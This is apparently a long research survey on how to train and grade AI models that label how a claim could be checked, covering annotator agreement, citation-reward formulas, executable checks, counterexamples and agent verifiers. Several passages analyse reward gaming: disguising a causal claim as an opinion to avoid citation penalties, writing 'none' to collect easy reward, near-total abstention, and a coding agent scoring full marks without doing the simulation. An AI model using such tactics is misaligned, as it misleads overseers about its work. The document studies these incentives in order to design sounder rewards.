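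In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators decided which facts were verifiable in four models' answers to questions about videos. They agreed 73.7% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and if each annotator had called half the facts verifiable, it would correspond to a kappa of only 0.47. "Verifiable" meant that someone could see or hear the thing in the video, so general knowledge, such as the fact that cars are vehicles, counted as unverifiable, though most people would call it checkable. Wan and colleagues attributed the disagreements mainly to one annotator missing subtle claims, so they kept any fact that either annotator had marked as verifiable. When the annotators then judged whether the cited moments of video supported the facts, they agreed 86.1% of the time.

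Annotators may find it harder to agree on what a claim asserts than on whether a sentence contains one. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators of scientific papers reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether a sentence contained a claim, based on 60 sentences, and 0.46 on the relation the claim asserted. For example, one claim was that one kind of information "complements well" another. One annotator recorded this relation as "is suited for" and another as "is comparable to". Refuting these two relations would take different experiments, so two annotators could agree that a sentence is checkable and still write incompatible labels.

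Language models also have trouble agreeing on labels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a test in which seven models used the same written rules to classify 186 research claims by the level of evidence that each claim's wording required. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Agreement was higher, at 0.66, on the level of evidence that the method behind each claim provided. This is one of the few results that bear directly on naming a check, because a causal claim needs a different kind of check from a claim that two things occur together.

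### Objective claims are not always easier

In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) took 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. A model tagged 444 as objective and 356 as subjective. Two models then read the discussion between reviewers and authors and judged how far it supported each claim. The two models disagreed on 320 claims (40%), and a person broke the ties.

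The disagreement rate was 41.4% for objective claims and 38.2% for subjective ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that an objective claim requires finding one detail in a long manuscript, so two models may look at different passages. But for these verdicts the models read the authors' replies, not the manuscript, so this explanation doesn't fit well. The models disagreed about whether the evidence supported a claim, not whether it was checkable, so classifying a claim as checkable doesn't make the result of the check clear, at least to these models. Two people who independently judged 300 of the claims agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96.

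Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, provide a different warning. They built a dataset of 61,514 claims in 30 languages, all of which fact-checking organisations had already investigated. To clean it, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, remove unverifiable claims, meaning ones that were cut short or depended on a picture or video. The model rejected many claims that were verifiable. GPT-4 rechecked the rejections and reversed many of them, though Saju and colleagues don't give an error rate. (Separately, GPT-4o declined to call 43% of the final claims true or false, which is not the same as calling them uncheckable.)

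In the finished dataset, tone is also a poor guide to whether a claim can be checked. GPT-3.5 Turbo tagged 60% of the claims as opinions because of how the speaker had phrased them, and when the researchers reviewed 50 of its tags, they agreed with 48. Yet fact-checkers had reached a verdict on all of these claims. One claim tagged as an opinion was that Bernie Sanders's health plan would let Republican governors take away people's Medicaid, which someone can partly test by reading the plan. A model that wrote "none" beside every claim that sounded like an opinion would mislabel many claims like this.

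### What a grader can reward

Annotator disagreement limits how accurately any grader can score the choice between a check and "none". When two annotators disagree, a label can match only one of them. With 73.7% agreement, even the best possible set of labels would match the two annotators 87% of the time on average. With disagreement on one sentence in eight, the limit is about 94%. Automatic graders also make mistakes. In Wan and colleagues' tests on 580 sentences, the best model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on verifiable sentences and its accuracy on unverifiable ones) was 84.2%.

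The effect on training depends on whether the grader's mistakes are scattered or systematic. Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 when it agrees with the model's label and 0 otherwise, and gets the category wrong with probability e. The right label then gets an average reward of 1 − e, and the wrong one gets e. If e is 0.13, those averages are 0.87 and 0.13, so scattered mistakes slow learning, but training still favors the right label.

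The reward favors the wrong label for any type of claim where e is above one half. If the grader treats "the inspectors treated passengers cruelly" as pure opinion seven times in ten, the model earns an average of 0.7 for writing "none" and 0.3 for pointing to the video. Writing "none" is also easier, because the model doesn't have to find a check. The model would learn to repeat the grader's error, and its labels would still look consistent.

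Some training methods already use a model's ratings of what is verifiable. Magomere and colleagues include these ratings in their reward, and *Think Through Uncertainty* penalises a whole answer if its verifiability score is too low. A model trained with that kind of penalty might score best by leaving out contested claims, including causal ones.

Developers could train only on clear cases. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false claims, kept only answers on which two models gave the same verdict for every claim. This removed 39% of the claims, and agreement between people rose from a kappa of 0.80 to 0.92. The same filter would make a reward for check labels more reliable, but the model would train on few claims with words like "affordable" and "safe", where readers probably need the most help.

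It might be better to have graders search for a workable check on a claim labelled "none" than to ask them which category the claim belongs to. The label means that no check exists, so a grader that found one could penalise the label as wrong. Wan and colleagues' annotators did agree more often once they had a particular piece of evidence to judge, although they had already set aside the facts they considered unverifiable. Failing to find a check would prove little, so some wrong "none" labels would still be rewarded. But a grader that thought of the inspectors' video could reject "none" for the claim about cruelty, even if annotators disagreed about whether the claim was a fact or an opinion.

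## Training experiments with citations and provenance labels

A grader for check labels would have to judge whether the named check could refute the claim. So far, developers have trained models on the easier task of attaching supporting sources to what they write. These experiments show which parts of a label a model can learn, and their reward formulas show how a model could score well with a poor label.

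### Learning to quote

DeepMind's GopherCite, an early example from 2022, sent the user's question to Google Search and passed the results to a language model with 280 billion parameters. The model wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page, in a fixed format. Software restricted the quotation to text on the page, so the model could not invent one. Because the model wrote the claim first, it could still choose a quotation to fit it.

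No good set of examples existed to train on, so Menick and colleagues prompted the original model for tens of thousands of answers and paid people to pick out the good ones, about 5,000 in all. They briefly fine-tuned the model on these, then had raters compare pairs of answers. The raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply, whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, and which answer they preferred. The researchers trained a smaller model on about 33,000 comparisons to predict these judgements, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The smaller model was given the quotation but not the page around it, so it could not detect a passage taken out of context.

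Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported from 50% to 61% on short factual questions, and from 36% to 46% on questions that asked for an explanation. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted score helped more, and the best versions reached 80% and 67%. The tests used only 115 and 121 questions, so these figures could easily be off by six or seven points. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

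An answer can be supported and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to draw false answers from models, raters called 59% of one GopherCite version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues blame the format as well as the raters. Hardly anyone has published a statement that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model has little to quote in support of the true answer. A check label could instead name a quick observation, such as whether a person who drinks Red Bull grows wings.

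A real quotation can also mislead by omission. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it. They suggest adding a second agent to look for quotations against the claim. A model that writes check labels has to do part of this work itself, by identifying where such evidence would appear if it existed.

### GenProve's three labels

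Of the training experiments, *GenProve* is the closest to the proposal. It trains a model to write an answer along with a label for each sentence. Each label identifies the supporting sentences in the supplied documents and describes how the model used each one. Suppose one sentence in a document gives the transit agency's weekday boardings as 200,000 in 2023, and the next sentence gives them as 230,000 in 2025.

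| Label | Meaning | Sentence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Copies the source, with at most small changes of grammar | The agency recorded 230,000 weekday boardings in 2025 |
| Compression | Condenses a longer passage | Weekday boardings went from 200,000 to 230,000 in two years |
| Inference | States something the source implies | Ridership grew by 15% |

The researchers built ReFInE, a set of 22,634 questions with documents and labelled answers, and kept 4,838 of them for testing. GPT-4o proposed the labels, and three annotators removed or corrected malformed ones. Experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each statement and whether the label type was right, and they revised or discarded answers that failed. This made the data clean, but it also meant that the model trained only on statements with support. An earlier labelling scheme had a fourth category,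 "other", which the researchers dropped because it was rare and ill-defined, so GenProve has no label that corresponds to "none".

Training began with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. The researchers then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward had two parts:

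reward = α × (similarity to the reference answer) + β × (match with the reference labels),

where α and β set the balance. For the second part, a program pairs each sentence of the reference answer with the closest sentence the model wrote and compares their labels. Suppose the reference cites sentence 3 as a quotation and sentence 5 as an inference, and the model cites sentence 3 as a quotation and sentence 5 as a compression. One of the model's two labels is right, and it has found one of the two in the reference, so precision and recall are both one half. The score is F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and here it is also one half. The model gets no credit for finding sentence 5, because it described the relation wrongly.

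The researchers compared the trained model with 14 others that had only instructions and an example. The table gives the results for some of them. The first column is the label score, from 0 to 100. The other columns are people's ratings of each kind of label, from 0 to 5, on a sample of 200 questions.

| Model | Label score (F1) | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
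| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for this task | 32.5 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

GenProve's label score beat all 14 models, but none of them is newer than 2025, and a current model might do much better from instructions alone. GPT-5's results also cast some doubt on the label score. GPT-5 came near the bottom on F1, yet the raters gave its labels 3.17 overall, behind only GenProve and Gemini. The automatic score requires the same source sentence and type as the reference, so it probably penalizes sensible labels that the annotators didn't choose.

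Inference matters most for the proposal, and it got the lowest ratings for every model in the table except Qwen3-8B, which did even worse on compression. A reader can check a quotation by looking at it, but the claim that the fare cut caused most of the rise would at best be an inference, and even GenProve's inference labels scored below 2 out of 5. The models may be somewhat better at inference than the ratings suggest, because raters had to give the model a 0 for inference if the reference answer contained one and the model never used that label. The average therefore mixes wrong labels with missing ones. Quotations also dominated the training data, so the model had less practice with the harder kinds.

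Finding the right document was much easier. GenProve's F1 was 92.4 when the researchers counted only which documents the model cited, ignoring sentences and label types. Labels would therefore often point the overseer to the right report, but they would be much less reliable at identifying the right line and explaining what it showed.

Most of the improvement in labelling came from supervised training, in which the model learns by imitating examples. Qwen3-8B scored 32.5 with instructions alone, 50.5 after supervised training and 51.2 after further reinforcement learning. Since the score requires the right source sentence, supervised training must have taught the model more than the format. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on the overall quality of the text and labels together, raising a judge model's score from 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5.

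The researchers also tried each half of the reward alone. With only the answer reward, the label score fell to 24.7, far below its level after supervised training. With only the label reward, the label score rose to 60.3, but the answers got worse, and their BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference wording, fell from 42 to 25. A model rewarded only for its labels can apparently improve them by changing the content of its answers. For check labels, that might mean replacing a useful causal claim with a dull figure that is easy to look up.

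### Citation rewards for research agents

GenProve's reward requires a reference answer with expert labels. Research agents write long reports on questions that have no single right answer, so developers usually have a judge model score each report against a rubric, a list of criteria the report should meet. *DR Tulu* (2025) is an open research agent trained this way. Its instructions are to mark the exact words of every non-trivial claim, attach the supporting search results, and leave filler uncited. The conference version of the paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, describes how the rubrics change during training to reflect what the agent finds in its searches.

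*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts DR Tulu's citation reward. Half of the total reward comes from the rubric, a fifth from the format, a fifth from citations and a tenth from doing enough searches. To calculate the citation part, a program splits the report into cited and uncited claims, and a judge model gives each claim two marks.

For a cited claim, recall is 1 if the source fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is 1 if the source is relevant and 0 if it isn't. An uncited claim gets 1 for precision, because it has no irrelevant citation. Its recall is 0 if the judge decides that it needed a source and 1 if it didn't. The score for the claim is again

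2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision).

The model cites a news story for the bus ridership figures. The story gives both numbers but doesn't identify them as weekday averages, so the judge rates the support as partial. The model gives no citation for the causal claim or the value judgement about the buses.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday boardings rose from 200,000 to 230,000 (cited, partly supported) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
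| The fare cut caused most of the rise (factual, uncited) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The policy was worth its cost (value judgement, uncited) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 0.56. Suppose the model rewrites the second claim as "All in all, the fare cut has been a real success with riders", and the judge decides that this needs no source. The claim's score goes from 0 to 1, and the mean rises to 0.89. The new sentence still leaves readers believing that the cut brought in the riders.

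The model could have searched for evidence on the causal claim instead. A source that partly supported the claim would have raised the mean to 0.78, and one that fully supported it would have raised the mean to 0.89. The model gets the same 0.89 without searching by disguising the claim as an opinion.

The judge's instructions require a citation for concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions, and exempt transitions, restatements and summaries of claims that already have one. They don't mention value judgements. A causal claim at the end of a paragraph of cited figures can easily pass for a summary of them, which needs no citation.

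Leaving the causal claim out would also raise the mean, to 0.83, but it could lower the rest of the reward by more than it gains. The mean makes up 60% of the citation reward, which is a fifth of the total, so the omission would add about 0.03 to the total. Zhu and colleagues' rubrics have seven criteria on average. If one of seven equally weighted criteria required the cause of the rise, the omission would lose about 0.07. A disguised claim gains 0.04 and might still satisfy that criterion. Even a difference of 0.04 can decide which of several similar answers the training reinforces, because GRPO compares answers to the same question with one another. These incentives are inferred from the reward formula, and a model may not find or follow them.

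The marks for support are also generous. Under the judge's instructions, a claim is fully supported if the source backs "most" of its information. If the source contradicts a small part of the claim, that still counts as partial support and scores 0.67. This may be reasonable for a long sentence in a literature review, but the contradicted part could be the year or a quantifier such as "most", which is what a refuting check would test.

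The remaining 40% of the citation reward is for presentation. It goes up if the citations point to pages the agent retrieved, if they are spread evenly through the text, and if there are at least six different sources. A short answer might need only two sources, so the six-source threshold encourages padding.

Agents cite better after training with these rewards. On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised the citation precision of Zhu and colleagues' model from 84 to 92 out of 100, and its citation recall from 61 to 72, compared with supervised training alone. DR Tulu's precision rose from 65 to 89 and its recall from 52 to 74. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the citation reward, because the rubrics and the other rewards changed the model at the same time. DR Tulu's citation scores were slightly higher after 1,000 training steps than after 1,900, while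 its rubric score kept rising. Another system, which runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed series of steps, scored 92 for precision and 81 for recall on the same benchmark, so good citations don't require this kind of training.

### Stopping agents from padding their citations

Rewarding a model for citations can train it to cite too much. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed a reward called CaRR to prevent this. They trained agents on puzzles with several clues, along the lines of "Which city has a mayor who once drove a bus, and cut its fares in the year its football team won the cup?" If the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent can guess from one clue and skip the rest.

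CaRR splits the puzzle into separate statements, such as "the mayor of this city is this person" and "this person once drove a bus". The agent gets credit for a statement if it names the people and places involved, if the pages it cites support the statement, and if a chain of other supported statements connects it to the final answer. The reward counts pages from at most 20 citations, so the agent can't earn credit by citing everything it opened. A wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its evidence, and a right answer gets 0.7 plus up to 0.3, depending on how its evidence compares with the best in its group.

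When the agents could search extensively, CaRR raised average accuracy across four benchmarks by 8 points for a small model and 6 for a larger one, compared with training on the final answer alone. Zhang and colleagues also counted the evidence on questions that all versions of the larger agent had finished. These questions had about ten statements each.

| Training of the larger agent | Pages cited | Statements supported and connected to the answer |
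|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Then rewarded for the final answer | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Then rewarded for the answer and the evidence (CaRR) | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Training only for right answers slightly reduced the evidence the agent gave. CaRR reversed this, but about half of the statements still had no supported link to the agent's answer.

In two experiments with the small model, they weakened the reward. When evidence no longer had to connect to the answer, the model learned to find people and places that fitted single clues but were unrelated to its answer, and its accuracy on the hardest benchmark fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. When wrong answers could also earn credit for evidence, accuracy fell to 13.3%, lower than before reinforcement learning. Few answers were right early in training, so the method often reinforced wrong ones that happened to have good evidence.

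That second result complicates training models to write check labels. Labels are most useful on false claims, and rewarding a model only when its answer is right would never teach it to write good labels for those claims. But a single score that rewards good labels on wrong answers could make the answers worse, as it did here.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, addressed padding more directly. Their judge model scores how much of the necessary evidence the cited documents cover and subtracts a penalty for irrelevant citations. Coverage has three times the weight of the penalty, so an agent unsure about a document would often score higher by citing it.

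The main aim of these experiments was to teach search agents to reply "not enough information" when they should. In one experiment, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining to answer 0.05. A model trained this way without prior supervised training ended up declining 99.9% of questions. Declining takes no work and always earns a reward, and the same would be true of writing the label "none" if the grader gave it a fixed reward.

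Zhang, Fan and colleagues varied the reward for declining to answer. It was higher on questions an earlier version of the model had usually got wrong, and it dropped whenever the model started declining too often. In a model that had supervised training first, the share of attempted questions it got right rose from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions it got right fell only from 55% to 53%. These results come from the whole method, so they don't show what the penalty for irrelevant citations contributed.

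Training can also do without a judge's opinion. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a citation from a passage in a published paper and rewarded a small model for finding the cited paper. Training on only 350 passages raised the model's success rate from 49% to 60%, although a larger model without this training reached 72%. Such a reward is hard to game, but it treats every other suitable source as wrong. That would be a serious flaw for check labels, because several different checks can often refute the same claim.

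### What a reward for check labels would have to add

All of these rewards, except the one for declining, are given for finding support. A label could get the maximum score on any of them without naming anything that could count against the claim. GenProve warns that correct labels can leave out evidence against the claim.

A developer could reward labels for naming checks that can refute a claim by testing each label on a true claim and a false version of it. For example, if the developer knows that "boardings reached 230,000 in 2025" is true, the false version could say 260,000. The developer would then run the check named in the label on both versions. A label naming the agency's table would be rewarded, because the table supports the true version and contradicts the false one. Labels naming the press release about the fare cut or a news story saying that ridership is up would not be rewarded,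 because the press release doesn't address either version and the news story is consistent with both.

To test their rubrics, Zhu and colleagues changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports and had a judge model score both versions. The judge gave the original the higher score 94% of the time when the rubrics had the supporting evidence attached, compared with 87% when a model had written the rubrics from the question and search results. A grader seems to catch more errors when it has the right evidence, so developers would probably need to collect evidence for each training question in advance.

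False twins only work if the developer knows the truth. For forecasts, developers could use past events and give the model only documents from before the outcome, though the outcome may also be in its training data. For causal claims, they could use questions that large experiments have settled, but there are few of these. A model that learned to name checks for claims about drug trials also might not do it well for claims about bus fares.

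The reward for "none" would have to be lower than the reward for a working check, even when the grader has searched for one without success. The grader should also compare the answer with an earlier draft, written before the model was told it would have to label anything. If the draft said "the fare cut caused most of the rise" and the labelled answer says "a real success with riders", the grader could penalize the answer for leaving the original claim unlabelled.

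Finally, the reward for the label has to be separate from the reward for the answer, or training may improve the labels but make the answers less accurate, as happened in some versions of GenProve's and CaRR's training. The simplest arrangement is probably the one Kim and Lee used for maths solutions, in which one model answers and another explains. The second model could earn a full reward for a label that exposes the first model's mistake. However, it would have no more information than the overseer about where the first model got its figures.

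## Checks a computer can run

A grader has less to judge when a label names an executable check, meaning a program, query or formal proof that a computer can run. In the bus example, a database query could refute the ridership figure, and one line of arithmetic could refute a wrong cost per trip. Most of the evidence on executable checks comes from maths and programming, so it applies best to claims about figures.

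### Letting a program do the arithmetic

In 2022, language models often reasoned correctly but made arithmetic errors. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write a short Python program instead, with a named variable for each quantity, and took the program's output as the answer. OpenAI's Codex solved 72% of grade-school word problems this way, compared with 66% when it reasoned in prose. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a much larger one, the scores fell to 61% with programs and 23% with prose. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, so the errors came mainly from the arithmetic.

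*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tried the same idea on questions about company accounts, and Codex's accuracy on one set rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. Without worked examples, models sometimes put their reasoning in comments, which the computer ignores, so the researchers made the models less likely to produce the comment symbol.

Current models need much less help with arithmetic, but a program still has an advantage over a citation. The answer comes from running the program, so the model can't have produced it first and attached the program afterwards, unless it typed the number into the code.

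However, the program can answer the wrong question. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves and sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon. A grocery store then returns 6 unsold loaves. How many does the bakery have left? A model reasoning in prose subtracted the returned loaves. A program with the same mistake would look like this:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
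left = baked - sold - returned
```

Python runs this without an error and gives 62. The right answer is 74, because the returned loaves go back on the shelf. Rerunning the program would give 62 every time.

Someone who had read only the question could find the program's mistake without working out the answer. If the store had returned more loaves, the bakery should have more left. But changing the number returned from 6 to 10 makes the program's answer fall from 62 to 58, which refutes the program.

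The same limit applies to logic puzzles. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a model translates a puzzle into symbols and a conventional solver works out the answer. The solver guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct.

### Tying a number to its record

A model can copy the wrong number even when it has the right table. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) uses the software that displays the answer to check for this error. The application fetches records from a database, each with an identifier, place, year, value and unit. The model tags each number it uses with the record's identifier. The display software then looks up the record and compares the values.

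The application chooses how strict to be. It can require an exact match, allow rounding, treat "230K" as 230,000, or accept a near miss if the text includes a word such as "about". A number gets a "verified" mark only if it matches. A number without a tag appears with no mark, and one that fails the comparison gets a warning. The software adds the mark, so a model gains nothing by typing a tick next to a made-up figure. (An earlier method, SymGen, also put references to data in the text, which makes checking by hand easier, but it doesn't stop a wrong number from appearing.)

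In Solatorio's demonstration, the database listed the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the software added a warning because the demonstration required an exact match. The model also wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although the record shown does not mark the figure as a projection. PCN cannot catch this because it compares only the values. Similarly, "boardings *fell* to 230,000" would get the mark if the tag pointed to the 2025 record.

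The rounding rule rounds both the claimed and the recorded number before comparing them. An application that allowed rounding to whole percentages would therefore accept a claim of 6.4% when the record is 5.7%, since both round to 6%. Rounding only the record would fix this.

Solatorio acknowledges that readers may think the mark covers the whole sentence. PCN also doesn't yet cover figures calculated from several records, so the 15% rise in boardings would stay unmarked. PCN depends on the model to add the tags, and Solatorio doesn't report how often it succeeds.

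### A claim that was hard to find and is easy to check

Some claims that take mathematicians decades to settle can be checked in minutes. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point in a space to another point by formulas that use only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches the space around each point. As Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a nonzero determinant means the map can be undone near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one completely.

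In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a one-line post on X that the conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5, as the university magazine Monash Lens recounts in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The map takes three numbers x, y and z to these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
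- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Nothing can undo a map that does this, because there would be no way to tell which of the three points to go back to. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check it. For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the three formulas give

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

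−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The other half of the check is confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes more algebra. A Quantum Calculus blog post, *Jacobian conjecture solution*, includes a short program that verifies the example. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed both halves using the proof assistant Isabelle, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Their proof also covers every higher dimension, but they make no claim about two dimensions.

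Under Popper's asymmetry, one exception is enough to refute a universal statement. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) lists ten notable conjectures that AI refuted in 2026. A label that reads "find one exception" is more useful now that an overseer can have a model search for one. If the statement is true, no exception exists, and it needs a proof instead.

### When the program tests a different claim

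A proof assistant checks a formal statement, but someone has to make sure the statement means the same as the original claim. For the causal claim about the buses, a program can compare ridership growth in other cities with 7.5%, but it doesn't check whether those cities were the right ones to compare.

In mathematics too, a counterexample can address a different statement from the one being tested. Sra mentions an AI's attempted disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture that reportedly failed because it used a kind of group the conjecture excludes. He includes a counterexample in his own collection only if it keeps all the original assumptions. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes how to train models to write formal counterexamples. An appendix to the paper corrects an example that used the wrong formal target in an earlier draft.

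Some systems therefore don't let the model write the statement to be proved. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), the model proposes an input on which a program should fail, and software produces the formal goal by negating the program's specification. The system also tests whether the same assumptions would prove something plainly false, because contradictory assumptions imply everything and would make the refutation worthless. *Maestro* (2026) treats a statement as false only if the proof passes in Lean, another proof assistant, with the original assumptions unchanged. Otherwise it reports the claim of falsehood as unverified.

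Tests of ordinary software give weaker guarantees because they try only some of the possible cases. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents, includes a task to simulate fluid flow. A 134-line program that simulated nothing got full marks by using exact solutions printed in the task description and setting an error measure to zero. The three strongest models wrote real simulations, but nobody could tell that from their scores.

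In another task, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer. The reference was wrong because it included a scale factor that the instructions never defined. This illustrates Duhem's point that a failed check can come from a fault in the check rather than in the claim.

### Whether models can write tests that refute

The best-known test of this skill is the REFUTE benchmark, introduced in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It contains 324 wrong programs from programming contests. For each one, the model has to find an input that makes the program fail. A computer then runs the wrong program and a correct one on that input and compares the results.

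OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest model tested, found inputs that broke just under 9% of the programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Even with a correct program to compare against, it succeeded on only 9.3%. The researchers had excluded programs that random inputs could break, so it would probably have done better on ordinary bugs.

These figures are now out of date. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* still cited the 9% in June 2026, and nobody appears to have published newer scores on the benchmark, but models have improved a great deal at similar tasks. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 50 programs with known security flaws, and a description of each flaw, to GPT-5.6 Luna. For each program, the model had to find an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one, and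 it succeeded on 37. *Learning to Disprove* also reports that training made models better at both suggesting counterexamples and proving that they work.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can present evidence in a form that a checking program accepts, which is closer to writing a label. In one task, the model has to show that two networks have different structures. The checker secretly picks one of them, shuffles the names of its points and gives the result to the model to identify. A capable model can always do this if the networks differ, but if they have the same structure it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

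GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62 of the 100 tasks, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. Shu and colleagues examined 40 tasks with several rounds of questions. Sol failed 16, and in eight of those it had found the right method but made another mistake, such as breaking the rules of the exchange. A model may therefore correctly identify what would settle a claim but still write a check that doesn't run.

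### Turning a hypothesis into a series of tests

A single failing input can show that a program is wrong, but claims about biology or bus passengers usually depend on noisy data. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests a hypothesis several times while limiting the overall risk of a false positive.

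One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. A model proposes a test, such as checking whether the gene's activity rises and falls with that of genes related to interleukin-2. Another model writes the code, runs it on existing data and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no link.

Running test after test until one succeeds would produce many false positives. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value,

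e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1,

and multiplying the e-values together. With κ = ½, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (2√p). If there is no link, each e-value averages at most 1, and so does the product. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 no more than a tenth of the time. POPPER therefore accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10, which limits false positives to 10% however many tests it runs.

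For ZAP70, the first test gave p = 1, so the product was 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave p = 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.8. (These totals fit κ = ½ if the failed third test counts as p = 1, which halves the product.)

On three datasets shuffled to remove any real link, POPPER accepted between 8% and 10% of hypotheses, while a traditional way of combining p-values accepted between 17% and 31%. POPPER also accepted about 60% of true hypotheses. On one task, nine biologists and statisticians had error rates similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long.

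Despite its name, POPPER is designed to refute the statement that there is *no* link, not the hypothesis itself. Refuting that statement supports the hypothesis, but if the product stays below 10, the hypothesis is merely "unvalidated". A check label needs a check that could refute the claim itself. In the bus case, refuting "the fare cut had no effect" would leave open whether the cut caused most of the rise or a tenth of it.

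The error limit also depends on each test being relevant. If ZAP70 doesn't regulate interleukin-2, the two could still rise and fall together because a third gene drives both, and the test would wrongly support the hypothesis. POPPER uses a model to screen out irrelevant tests, and without this step false positives on the two biology tasks rose to 34% and 30%. The model was slightly more lenient than the researchers, rating 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, compared with their 77%. Shuffling the data probably also breaks correlations caused by a third gene, so the measured error rates may not include this kind of mistake.

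### A verifier that writes its own requirements

Agent-as-a-Verifier (Sun et al., November 2026) checks work done by AI agents. It divides the checking among six roles, all filled by language models, and uses an ordinary program to combine their results.

Suppose an agent has to use the transit agency's tables to find the city's average weekday boardings for 2023 and 2025, then save them to a file. The verifier receives the task, a log of the agent's actions, its final message and the files it left behind.

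| Role | Job | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Lists the claims in the agent's work and which ones depend on which | "The 2025 figure is 230,000" depends on "the agent downloaded the 2025 table" |
| Compiler | Lists the checks each claim has to pass | The 2025 figure in the file matches the agency's table |
| Critic | Attacks the list of checks | The 2025 figure could match while the 2023 figure is wrong |
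| Oracle | Proposes a way to run each check | A script that reads both tables |
| Executor | Runs it and saves the result | The script's output |
| Judger | Decides whether the result settles the check | The script read the agency's tables and not the agent's own copy |

The extractor's list is called a claim graph because it records how the claims depend on one another. The extractor finishes the graph before any check runs, so the results can't influence which claims get tested.

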